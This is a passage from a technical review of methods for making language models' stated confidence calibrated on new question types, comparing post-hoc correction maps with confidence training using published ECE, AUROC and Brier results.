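The calibrator that reads the question improved both models on Kalshi, perhaps because it had learned from the text which kinds of event are rare. It also trained on 7,824 questions, compared with 1,917 for the two simpler maps, and used human forecasts as well as outcomes.

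## Can one correction be built to hold across question types?

A calibration map that uses only the stated probability makes the same correction to a law question and an arithmetic question when their stated probabilities are the same, so a correction that holds across question types needs other information. Methods for building such a correction differ in how much information they need from the new question type. Researchers developed most of these methods for image classifiers or internal token probabilities.

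| Method | Needed from the new type | Tested on | Tested on types absent from the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refitting only the intercept | A few dozen labelled answers | Stated confidence, indirectly | Not applicable |
| Adaptive Platt scaling | Labelled answers | Stated confidence | No |
| Multicalibration | Labelled answers from the groups it belongs to | Token probabilities | No |
| Local Platt scaling | Labelled answers to similar questions | Token probabilities | Partly |
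| Few-shot recalibration | About 20 unlabelled questions | Token probabilities | Yes, on one dataset |
| Multi-domain temperature scaling | Nothing | Image classifier scores | Yes |

### Refitting the intercept with a few labels

If the new type differs from the source questions mainly in how often the model is right, the Platt slope should carry over and only the intercept should change. One can then keep the source slope a and choose the new intercept b so that the corrected probabilities of the labelled answers add up to the number of right ones:

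Σ σ(a · logit(cᵢ) + b) = number of right answers.

Suppose the source slope is 0.5 and someone labels 50 answers from a new type, half stated at 95% and half at 80%. If 35 are right, the solution is b = −0.20, which corrects 95% to 78% and 80% to 62%.

The main weakness is sampling noise. With 35 right answers out of 50 labelled questions, the 95% range for the model's true accuracy runs from about 56% to 81%. If the true accuracy were at the low end, a stated 95% should become 66%, and at the high end, 87%. A stated 80% should become 47% at the low end and 75% at the high end. With 200 labels, the accuracy range narrows to 63–76%, and with 1,000, to 67–73%.

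Even a noisy refit can be better than keeping the old intercept. In the extreme case where a model always states the same number, the corrected value is an estimate of its accuracy. An estimate from 50 labels has a standard error of 6.5 points at 70% accuracy, while the error of the old correction is the difference in accuracy between the two question types. Refitting is therefore better on average if the accuracies differ by more than 6.5 points. A penalty that pulls the new intercept towards the old one is a compromise, much like what hierarchical Platt scaling does for forecasting sources. The penalty also helps with very easy questions. A model that is right 98% of the time has a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 50 questions, and without a penalty the fit would then correct every probability to 100%.

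Fitting a correction on only a few labels can also worsen calibration if the model is already nearly calibrated. Li and colleagues fitted a temperature on 20 labelled answers from each target set of exam questions, which raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of PaLM 2-L's token probabilities from 0.063 to 0.079. Afrin and Shihab's judges improved with only 16 labels, but they started out much worse calibrated.

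Refitting the intercept cannot correct a change in the slope, like the one for Qwen3 8B between GSM8K and GSMHard. Fifty labels are rarely enough to detect such a change.

### One intercept for each subject

The closest test of this idea on stated confidence comes from Sicilia and Alikhani (2025), in *Adaptive Platt Scaling with Causal Interpretations for Self-Reflective Language Model Uncertainty Estimates*. Their method asks for confidence twice. The model answers and states a confidence z₁, then a second prompt asks it to re-analyse its answer and state a new confidence z₂. It might say 70% at first and 40% after checking. A logistic regression combines the two:

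log-odds of being right = α₁z₂ + α₂z₁z₂ + α₃z₁ + β₀ + Σ βᵢdᵢ.

Here dᵢ is 1 if the question belongs to subject i and 0 otherwise, so βᵢ shifts the intercept for that subject. The product z₁z₂ lets the effect of one confidence depend on the other.

The researchers tested four models, including Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small 3, on logic puzzles, hard exam questions and predictions about how conversations would end. They used 1,200 questions from each set, 60% for fitting and 40% for testing. They measured performance with the Brier skill score, the percentage by which the Brier score improves on the score from stating the average accuracy as the confidence for every answer. Ordinary Platt scaling on the first confidence scored 3.2% on average, and the full method scored 5.0%. Most of the gain came from the logic puzzles, where the score rose from 5.0% to 9.5%. On the exam questions, it rose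 only from 2.8% to 2.9%.

Sicilia and Alikhani also tested the formula with parts removed for Llama 3.1 8B, and found that combining the two confidences helped more than giving each subject its own intercept. With only the second confidence and one shared intercept, the score was 0.8%. Separate intercepts for each subject raised it to 2.0%, a gain that would lower the Brier score by only 0.003 if the model were right half the time. Keeping the shared intercept but adding the first confidence and the product of the two raised the score to 3.2%. Making both changes raised it to 3.9%.

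The fitted intercepts still differed a lot. Among the exam subjects, the intercept was −0.3 for psychology and −2.0 for law. If the formula corrects a pair of confidences to 50% in psychology, it would correct the same pair to 15% in law. Each intercept was probably fitted to about 50 answers, which gives it a standard error of around 0.3, so noise alone is unlikely to explain a difference of 1.7.

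For a subject outside the fitting data, every dᵢ is zero, so the formula applies no shift to β₀, which is presumably the intercept for the fit's baseline subject. All the reported shifts are negative, so that baseline was probably an easy subject, and the formula would be overconfident on a hard new one. The terms for the two confidences don't require a subject label and could carry over, but only if a drop from 70% to 40% means the same on new questions, which Sicilia and Alikhani did not test.

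A correction can use other features in place of the subject labels. *Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies* (2025) proposes multivariate Platt scaling for models that write database queries, which combines the usual score with information about the parts of each query. Such a correction transfers only if the features predict mistakes the same way on new questions.

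### Multicalibration

Multicalibration requires probabilities to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list, even if the groups overlap, as mathematics questions and school-level questions do. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018, and Detommaso and colleagues applied it to language models in 2024.

For a group g and a probability p, let Δ(p, g) be the accuracy of the group's answers at p, minus p. The group's calibration error is the average of Δ(p, g)² over its answers. Probabilities are multicalibrated up to a tolerance α if, for every group on the list,

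average of Δ(p, g)² < α / (share of all answers that belong to g).

The guarantee is weaker for small groups. With α = 0.001, the typical gap can be as large as 4.5 points in a group with half of the answers and 22 points in a group with 2% of them.

The basic algorithm repairs one gap at a time:

1. Round all probabilities to a grid, such as multiples of 10%.
2. For each combination of a grid value and a group, multiply the squared gap by the share of answers concerned.
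3. Take the combination with the largest result and move its answers to their observed accuracy.
4. Round again, and repeat until every group is within the tolerance.

Suppose a model states 80% for each of 300 answers, which include two overlapping groups, answers to mathematics questions and answers to school-level questions. The table shows the probability assigned to each kind of answer after each correction.

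| Kind of question | Answers | Right | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 | Repair 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, school level | 50 | 70% | 60% | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Mathematics, advanced | 50 | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Other subjects, school level | 100 | 90% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Other subjects, advanced | 100 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The first repair lowers the probabilities for all the mathematics answers to 60%, their average accuracy. This is too low for the school-level answers, so the third repair raises their probabilities, and the fourth then lowers those for the advanced answers. The process always ends, because each repair reduces the mean squared error, which can't fall below zero. Detommaso and colleagues give a limit of 4/α² rounds.

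On real data, this algorithm tends to overfit because some combinations contain very few answers. The researchers therefore changed it to adjust all answers above or below a value instead of only those exactly at it, fit a small Platt map instead of a constant shift, and stop when the error on held-out answers no longer falls.

The user has to supply the groups. One way is to convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and cluster the embeddings. The other is to have a language model annotate each prompt by answering questions about it, such as whether it requires at least high-school knowledge. Annotation gives groups that people can understand, but it adds a model call for every prompt.

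Detommaso and colleagues tested four models on six question sets, using a random 80% of each set for fitting and the rest for testing. They corrected p(True), the internal probability that the model assigns to its answer being true. The table averages the published Brier scores over the six sets.

| Correction | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.337 |
| Basic multicalibration | 0.244 |
| One Platt map for all answers | 0.215 |
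| Platt-style fit with one shift per group | 0.213 |
| Improved multicalibration | 0.212 |

Correcting the scores without using groups produced nearly all the improvement. Adding groups lowered the Brier score by only another 0.002, and a simple shift for each group did about as well as full multicalibration. Groups mattered a little more for calibration within MMLU subjects, where the average squared calibration error fell from 0.091 to 0.027 with one Platt map and to 0.023 with multicalibration. Part of the remaining error is probably noise, because some subjects have few test questions.

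A multicalibrated correction still holds when known groups are mixed in new proportions. If answers given an 80% probability are right 80% of the time on capitals and also on citations, they are right 80% of the time on any mixture of the two. This solves the problem of a model that looked calibrated only because half the questions were about capitals. Multicalibration doesn't help with subjects missing from the fitting data or with changes in the questions within a group. Detommaso and colleagues say their guarantees hold only for prompts distributed like those in the fitting set.

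Researchers are still studying how to choose the groups. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) starts with a given list of groups and adds new ones based on a signal from the model's written reasoning. The added groups could be useful on new subjects if signs of faulty reasoning are similar in every subject.

### Local Platt scaling

Local Platt scaling fits a separate Platt map to each cluster of similar questions. Lin and colleagues proposed it in April 2026 for models that revise computer code. It works as follows:

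1. Convert each labelled task and the model's answer into an embedding, compress it to 20 numbers and add the confidence score.
2. Run a clustering program that finds dense groups and marks isolated cases as outliers.
3. Fit a Platt map to each cluster.
4. For a new case, find the most similar labelled case and use the map of its cluster.
5. If the new case is an outlier, use either one map fitted to all the data or the uncorrected score.

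The outlier rule makes this method interesting for new question types, because it allows for questions unlike any in the fitting data.

Lin and colleagues tested 14 models on repairing bugs, fixing security flaws and revising code after a reviewer's comment. The best confidence score was the lowest probability the model gave to any token in its answer, since a single wrong token can break a program. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) averaged over the 14 models. An answer counted as correct if it brought the code closer to the reference solution.

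| Task | Test cases | One Platt map | One map per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing bugs | 777 | 0.059 | 0.039 |
| Fixing security flaws | 1,041 | 0.034 | 0.030 |
| Revising after review | 900 | 0.185 | 0.104 |

The task with the largest gain is also the closest to a transfer test, because its fitting and test cases came from different collections. The two collections looked different when the researchers plotted their embeddings. For the other two tasks, the fitting and test cases involved the same kinds of automated warnings.

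The gains are probably overstated, however. The two clustering settings and the outlier rule can be combined in 60 ways, and Lin and colleagues appear to have reported the combination that tested best for each model. They also found that 20% to 40% of the test set was enough labelled data to choose the settings in practice. For the review task, that means 180 to 360 labelled answers, enough to refit an intercept directly.

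Changing the intercept might have removed much of the calibration error on this task. CodeLlama 70B improved the code in 72% of the test cases, and its ECE after ordinary Platt scaling was 0.26. If the errors were all underestimates, the corrected probabilities averaged about 46%, probably because the model had succeeded on only about half of the fitting cases. Raising that average to 72% would require increasing the intercept by about 1.1. An estimate of the model's accuracy from 50 labels would typically be off by six points, while local Platt scaling still left an ECE of 0.18.

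On the review task, leaving the scores of outliers uncorrected usually worked best. A correction fitted to all the data did worse on these unfamiliar cases than no correction. Correcting could likewise make scores worse on new question types, but this may not apply to stated probabilities, which are often much too high before correction.

The researchers also compared Platt scaling with a version without an intercept, which they call temperature scaling. For Llama 3.1 70B on security flaws, removing the intercept raised the ECE from 0.05 to 0.18, and they conclude that the intercept is important. But for CodeLlama 70B on the review task, removing it lowered the ECE from 0.26 to 0.21. An intercept can help when the fitting and test cases are similar but hurt when accuracy changes between them. Some of the difference may also come from the formula, which uses the probability itself instead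 of its log-odds. Without an intercept, this formula turns every score near zero into about 50%.

### Few-shot recalibration from unlabelled questions

The topics of a new set of questions are often known long before the answers. Few-shot recalibration, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses this information. A second language model reads about 20 of the new questions, without answers, and predicts how accurate the first model will be at each level of confidence.

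The second model learns from many artificial question sets. To make one of them, the researchers:

1. choose a few subjects at random, such as biology and history
2. choose random proportions, such as 80% and 20%
3. draw labelled questions in those proportions and compute the first model's accuracy above each confidence threshold
4. train the second model to predict these accuracies from 20 of the questions without their answers.

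The prediction is a precision curve, which gives the share of right answers among those above a confidence threshold. It can be converted into a calibration map by subtraction. Suppose the curve predicts 80% accuracy for the 50 answers above 70% confidence and 90% for the 30 answers above 80% confidence. That is 40 right answers in the larger group and 27 in the smaller one, so 13 of the 20 answers between 70% and 80% confidence, or 65%, should be right.

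Li and colleagues penalized overestimates of accuracy five times as heavily as underestimates in training, because trusting a wrong answer is usually worse than checking a right one. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 20,000 artificial sets and tested it on 2,000 new ones. The scores were token probabilities on MMLU exam questions and on XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE).

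| Correction | PaLM 2-L, MMLU | LLaMA 65B, MMLU | PaLM 2-L, XNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.063 | 0.109 | 0.059 |
| One curve for all subjects | 0.082 | 0.103 | 0.049 |
| One temperature for all subjects | 0.063 | 0.099 | 0.057 |
| Temperature from 20 labelled answers | 0.079 | 0.120 | 0.094 |
| Few-shot recalibration | 0.053 | 0.074 | 0.045 |
| The true curve for each set | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.011 |

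Few-shot recalibration had lower error in every column than anything except the true curve, which requires knowing all the answers. Twenty unlabelled questions were more useful than 20 labelled ones because the second model had already learned how accuracy varies between subjects. Few-shot recalibration still achieved only 19% to 38% of the error reduction that the true curve would have given.

Most of the test sets were new mixtures of subjects that the second model had seen in training. For a harder test, Li and colleagues held out 10 of the 150 domains in XNLI, each of which combines a genre, such as travel guides, with a language. They then used the predicted curve to choose a threshold above which 90% of answers should be right. The threshold met this target in 74% of the sets from unseen domains, compared with 75% for seen ones. Thresholds based on a single curve for all domains met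 it in 63%, and those based on a curve from 20 labelled answers met it in 43%. They did not report the ECE for unseen domains.

Even these domains were not entirely new. Each genre appears in 15 languages, so after 10 domains are held out, the training data still includes every genre in at least five languages. The result shows the method can handle a new combination of genre and language, which is a smaller change than going from law to arithmetic.

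A model's accuracy cannot be measured from unlabelled questions alone, so the method has to assume that similar-looking questions are about equally hard for the model. This assumption is reasonable for a subject close to the training subjects, but it could fail on TruthfulQA, whose questions about misconceptions look like ordinary trivia. The second model also learns the strengths of one particular first model, so a new version of the first model would require new training data. Li and colleagues limited their method to multiple-choice questions, and the models they tested are now several generations old.

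### Predicting the correction for each question

Multi-domain temperature scaling needs nothing from the new type in advance. Yu and colleagues proposed it in 2022 for image classifiers. It uses labelled data from several known types, which they call domains, to learn how the best temperature depends on the input:

1. Fit a separate temperature to each known domain.
2. Convert each image into an embedding, using the classifier's own internal features, and label it with the temperature of its domain.
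3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the temperature from the embedding.
4. For a new image, predict a temperature and use it to correct the classifier's probabilities.

The regression does not need a domain label for a new image, and it can give different temperatures to two images from the same domain.

Yu and colleagues tested it on photographs with artificial damage, microscope images of cells and pictures of landmarks. The table shows the ECE in percentage points for one of their classifiers, ResNet-50. The last column gives the result on new images from the known domains.

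| Images | Unseen, no correction | Unseen, one temperature | Unseen, predicted temperature | Known, predicted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged photographs | 6.87 | 5.70 | 4.55 | 3.84 |
| Cells | 26.22 | 13.78 | 5.25 | 2.85 |
| Landmarks | 11.36 | 10.75 | 9.76 | 9.90 |

In all three collections, the predicted temperature did better on unseen domains than a single temperature did, though not on every domain. The result for cells is the most impressive, since the researchers fitted the method on only four sets of experiments and tested it on 14 others. The photographs were an easier test because the damage in the unseen domains fell between the mildest and most severe damage in the known ones.

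Yu and colleagues also prove a limit on the error for a new domain. Leaving out a term for sampling noise, it is

error on the new domain ≤ Σ αₖ · (error on known domain k) + ½ · distance + λ.

The weights αₖ describe the mixture of known domains that best matches the new one, and the distance measures how much the new domain's inputs differ from that mixture's. The last term, λ, is the smallest total error a single map could have on the mixture and the new domain. It is large if the inputs look the same in both but need different corrections. One can estimate the distance from unlabelled data, but λ depends on answers that nobody has yet. The theorem therefore supports using the method on mixtures of known types but gives little assurance for a type unlike any of them.

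To apply the method to stated probabilities, the regression would have to predict an intercept as well as a temperature, because a temperature alone cannot lower a stated 90% below 50%, which is necessary on hard open questions. It should probably also predict 1/T instead of T. Shen's best temperatures for Gemma 3 4B were 3.24 on one question set and 57.8 on the other. A regression on T would heavily penalize predicting 100 instead of 57.8, although both turn a stated 90% into about 51%. It would penalize predicting 2 instead of 1 far less, although that turns a stated 90% into 75%.

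*Calibrating Language Models With Adaptive Temperature Scaling* applies the idea to language models by predicting a temperature for each token, but this corrects the model's internal probabilities rather than the ones it states. For stated probabilities, the best evidence comes from Dai and colleagues, whose calibrator takes both the question and the forecast as input. It still helped on Kalshi, where the simpler maps failed, but they tested it there on only two models.

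Another approach lets the model adjust its own confidence. In *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a model answers practice questions, states its confidence and receives a score for each answer. A summary of its past overconfidence or underconfidence then goes into the prompt for each new question. Across four models and three benchmarks, this reduced the average ECE by 58% without training the model. Unlike a fitted curve, a model that reads such a summary could in principle judge whether the advice applies to the question at hand. But if the practice questions were hard and the new ones are easy, advice to be less confident could make its confidence too low, just as a transferred intercept would.

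## Does training a model to state better probabilities transfer further than correcting them afterwards?

A calibration map that uses only the stated number gives any two answers stated at 80% the same corrected probability, but training can change the number the model states for each. In the earlier example, a model stated 80% for equal numbers of questions about capitals and citations, but was right on 95% of the capitals and 65% of the citations. Training could teach it to state those figures instead, which would raise the AUROC from 0.5 to 0.73.

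Sometimes a model's stated confidence gives a correction map little information to use. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) fitted a temperature to one model's stated confidence on the medical questions of MedQA. The best temperature, about 47.9, compresses the model's stated confidences, which ran from 50% to 100%, into the range from 50% to about 62% without changing the order of the answers.

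Training can improve the ranking only if the model has information about its own mistakes that its stated numbers leave out. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) examined a model's internal state at the point where it writes its confidence. The study concludes that this information is already present before calibration training, and that training improves how the model converts it into a number. If the information works the same way in every subject, the training should also help on subjects it left out. If the model learns only that physics questions are hard, its probabilities on law questions would not improve.

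### From general knowledge to medicine and law

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. Lin, Hilton and Evans had given all arithmetic questions of one kind the same target confidence in 2022. Steyvers and his colleagues instead set a target for each question:

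1. Sample ten answers and count how many match the most common one.
2. Look up how often the most common answer is right when that many samples agree. On one set of exam questions, agreement in eight of ten samples might mean that only 35% are right.
3. Add random noise of up to five percentage points, and train the model to give the most common answer with the resulting number.

The second step is a calibration map. When the researchers skipped it and trained on the raw agreement, the expected calibration error (ECE) after training was between 0.23 and 0.40, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 with the map. The AUROC was about the same either way. Training on agreement therefore improved the ranking, while most of the calibration came from using the map to make the training targets.

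The training data consisted of 4,800 questions from MMLU-Pro (exam questions, mostly with ten options), GSM8K and TriviaQA. The researchers then tested the model on new questions from these sets and on three sets not used in training: MetaMedQA (medical cases), LegalBench (legal reasoning) and TruthfulQA. The table shows GPT-4.1-mini before and after training.

| Question set | In the training data | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
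|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Yes | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| GSM8K | Yes | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| TriviaQA | Yes | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| MetaMedQA | No | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| LegalBench | No | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| TruthfulQA | No | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Discrimination improved on all three unseen sets, though by less than on the training sets. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the improvement came from probabilities that better separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Calibration gains transferred less reliably, and on TruthfulQA calibration got worse.

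The choice of training questions may explain this. The researchers left out many questions on which all ten samples agreed, which made the remaining ones harder. If GPT-4.1-mini was overconfident at every level, its ECEs before training mean it was right on at most 58% of the TriviaQA questions, 39% of MMLU-Pro and 25% of GSM8K. The version of TruthfulQA used had only two options per question, and the model's confidence on it was already close to its accuracy. Training on hard questions probably taught the model to be less confident than it should have been on this easier set. A transferred intercept would have had the same effect.

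Training also made the model's stated probabilities bunch less around a few values. With noise in the training targets, the model used 81 different values on TriviaQA, compared with 12 without noise. The extra values did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, as the average AUROC was 0.76 with noise and 0.77 without.

### Rating one answer and comparing two

Steyvers and colleagues also had the models choose which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Improvements did not transfer reliably between this task and rating single answers. Training on comparisons left the average ECE of the ratings on unseen sets unchanged and slightly lowered their AUROC. After training on ratings, GPT-4.1-mini was slightly worse at choosing the question on which its sampled answers agreed more.

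The researchers conclude that the model learns the two tasks as separate routines, but the evidence is a little mixed. After training on ratings, the model's score for choosing the question it got right rose from 0.66 to 0.74 on the medical set and from 0.70 to 0.74 on the legal set, although the researchers report no overall change on this measure.

Training on both tasks together worked better. For GPT-4.1-mini's ratings, it lowered the ECE to 0.15 on the medical and legal sets and 0.13 on TruthfulQA, and raised the AUROC on each by another 0.03 or 0.04. But the combined data had more than twice as many examples as the ratings data alone, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the variety of tasks. Calibration on TruthfulQA also remained slightly worse than before any training. For Llama, joint training improved the ratings but made the comparisons worse than training on comparisons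 alone.

### Training on one set of questions

A simpler method needs neither repeated samples nor a target confidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, train a model directly on whether each answer was right. The model computes a probability qᵢ of writing each confidence i from 0 to 100, and the loss is the expected Brier score over those possibilities:

loss = Σ qᵢ · (y − i/100)²,

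where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model has a 70% chance of writing "90%" and a 30% chance of writing "50%", the loss is 0.08 when the answer is right and 0.64 when it is wrong. The researchers prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model always writes the value closest to its true chance of being right.

Three small models were trained on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. They were also tested on GSM8K, TriviaQA, StrategyQA and TruthfulQA, which were not used in this training. The table averages the results over these four datasets.

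| Model | ECE on HotpotQA | ECE on unseen sets | AUROC on unseen sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.226 → 0.125 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.315 → 0.254 | 0.60 → 0.68 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.380 → 0.210 | 0.52 → 0.65 |

Neither measure got worse for any model on any unseen set. The lower ECE is weak evidence that training transfers further than a map, because the models were probably overconfident on most of these sets, and a map fitted on HotpotQA would also have lowered their confidence. The AUROC is better evidence. Llama's AUROC on GSM8K rose from 0.50 to 0.70 after training on HotpotQA alone. At 0.50, its stated confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones, and no increasing map could have changed that.

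The training also carried over to a different scale. When the researchers asked Llama for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence instead of a number, the AUROC averaged 0.65 over all five sets, compared with 0.57 for the untrained model. This transfer seems easier than the one from rating to comparing, perhaps because the model still rates one answer at a time and only the labels change.

### Between mathematics and code

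Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from a score for each, is now the usual way to train reasoning models. GRPO, in its standard form, rewards only right answers. A reward called RLCR also scores confidence. It gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared difference between the stated probability and that outcome. At a stated probability of 90%, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. Another method, DCPO, scores the answer and the confidence separately.

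Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with each of these on mathematics or on code, then tested it on both. The table shows the ECE.

| Training | Mathematics, trained on mathematics | Mathematics, trained on code | Code, trained on code | Code, trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.199 | 0.335 | 0.182 | 0.315 |
| RLCR | 0.159 | 0.170 | 0.075 | 0.228 |
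| DCPO | 0.217 | 0.205 | 0.153 | 0.330 |

The untrained model had an ECE of 0.472 on mathematics and 0.418 on code, and every kind of training lowered it in both domains. For RLCR and DCPO, training on code worked about as well for mathematics as training on mathematics did. Training on mathematics worked much less well for code, where RLCR's ECE was three times as high as after training on code. RLCR's discrimination differed much less. Its AUROC on code was 0.79 after training on mathematics and 0.82 after training on code, compared with 0.69 for the untrained model.

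ECE can fall after training without the model stating better probabilities. GRPO does not reward calibration, but on mathematics it raised accuracy by 27 percentage points and lowered ECE by 27 points. This would happen if the model's confidence stayed the same while its accuracy rose towards that confidence.

Fan and colleagues propose CREDO, a method that reserves one token for high confidence and one for low, and measures confidence by the probability of the first relative to the second instead of by a stated number. Training can adjust this continuous value directly, and it doesn't bunch as written numbers do. After training on code, CREDO had an ECE of 0.117 on mathematics, lower than the three other methods achieved even when trained on mathematics. But CREDO's confidence value is internal to the model, so someone who sees only the model's reply can't use it.

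Fine-tuning a model before reinforcement learning can also improve the probabilities it states. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does this with better-spread confidence values, and the added step improved AUROC and ECE on eight benchmarks like the training data and eight unlike it. The study also checked whether average confidence was higher on tasks the model solved more often. For DCPO, the rank correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.62 to 0.98 on mathematical tasks but only from 0.55 to 0.64 on general reasoning tasks. If each group had eight tasks, as the figures suggest, the second increase could easily be due to chance.

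### Confidence in reasoning and confidence in finding the evidence

Training on the wrong kind of task can do harm. *Confidence is Not Universal*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, divides tasks into two families: reasoning and retrieval, where the model mainly has to find or copy information. Confidence training transferred within each family, but training across the two families worsened both calibration and accuracy. What the model learned from retrieval did not carry over to reasoning.

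The proposed explanation is that confidence means something different in each family. Suppose a question asks how many years after its founding a company went public, and a long document contains both dates. The model could pick the wrong dates or subtract them incorrectly. If it has a 90% chance of finding the right dates and an 80% chance of then calculating correctly, its answer has a 72% chance of being right. A pure copying task carries almost no risk of miscalculation, so a model trained only on copying could learn to report just the probability that it found the right information. When the researchers separated the two kinds of uncertainty, ordinary fine-tuning transferred across the families again.

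*Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) supports transfer between reasoning tasks. Training on GSM8K improved calibration and accuracy on the harder problems in MATH-500 and the science questions in ARC-Challenge. The model also began to write longer replies and check its work when its confidence was low, although the training data had no examples of checking an answer. A calibration map cannot produce this effect because it adjusts the stated probabilities without changing the answers.

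The ConfTuner results fit this pattern only if HotpotQA counts as reasoning, which is plausible because its questions combine several facts. Even then, the benefit on GSM8K was uneven, as Qwen's ECE there stayed at 0.13.

Agents, which search the web or run code before they answer, mix both kinds of uncertainty. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) trained tool-using agents with rewards for accuracy and calibration, and reports that the improvement carried over from a local training environment to noisy web searches and to mathematics. One could also leave the agent unchanged and train a separate calibrator on features of its run, such as the number of failed searches. Like multivariate Platt scaling, this would transfer only if those features predicted failure the same way on new tasks.

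### Training compared with a refitted map

The main comparisons in these transfer studies omit the most obvious baseline, the untrained model with a Platt map fitted to a few labelled answers from the target questions. Steyvers and colleagues compare their trained models with untrained ones. The ConfTuner study also compares its method with a prompting method and two other training methods, and Fan and colleagues compare different kinds of reinforcement learning. The results therefore show that training helps on new question types, but not that it helps more than fitting a Platt map to those questions would.

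Two studies come close to making this comparison. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, tested the original and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU and TruthfulQA, each with and without temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression. These corrections alone greatly reduced calibration error, and adding fine-tuning often improved calibration further. However, the main results use the model's internal probabilities for the answer options. Its stated confidence was much less well calibrated, and the gains from training were generally smaller.

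*Wired for Overconfidence* uses stated confidence, but it adjusts the model's internal state without training the model, for instance by neutralising the components that inflate confidence. Platt scaling fitted on target answers had a lower ECE than the best internal adjustment on all four combinations of model and question set (0.008 to 0.036, compared with 0.018 to 0.103).

The missing comparison can be roughly estimated for the medical questions. The Brier score equals the mean squared gap between stated probability and accuracy plus the score that would remain after a perfect correction. The first term is at least the square of the ECE. The second depends on discrimination, and the table estimates it from the published AUROCs, assuming that GPT-4.1-mini is right on two thirds of the questions and that its log-odds are normally distributed with the same variance for right and wrong answers.

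| GPT-4.1-mini on MetaMedQA | AUROC | ECE | Brier score as stated | Brier score after a perfect refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.71 | 0.23 | at least 0.247 | 0.195 |
| Trained to rate answers | 0.75 | 0.18 | at least 0.215 | 0.183 |
| Trained to rate and compare | 0.79 | 0.15 | at least 0.192 | 0.169 |

On these assumptions, a refitted map would improve the untrained model more than training it to rate answers did. The model trained on both tasks would at best roughly match the untrained model with a refitted map. A real map fitted on 50 answers would be imperfect, so this ranking of methods could change. Training and refitting together should still work best, because training improves how the model ranks answers and refitting removes the remaining gap.

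Someone with a few dozen labelled answers and no access to the model's parameters therefore loses little calibration by refitting a correction map instead of training the model. Training has a clearer advantage when people use confidence to choose which answers to check, because only a better ranking of the answers helps with that. It also has a clearer advantage when there are no labelled answers from the new question type. The fair comparison then is with a map fitted on the training questions and applied to the new type, which the main comparisons also leave out.

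A direct test would score the trained and untrained models on the same new question type in three ways: with their stated probabilities, with a correction map fitted on the training questions, and with a map refitted on answers to the new questions. *EpiCaR* (2026) includes part of this design. It refits a temperature on 500 held-out questions for each model family and dataset, to separate the miscalibration that simple rescaling can remove from the rest. The maps must be fitted separately for each model, because training changes how often answers given a 90% probability are correct, which makes any earlier correction out of date.
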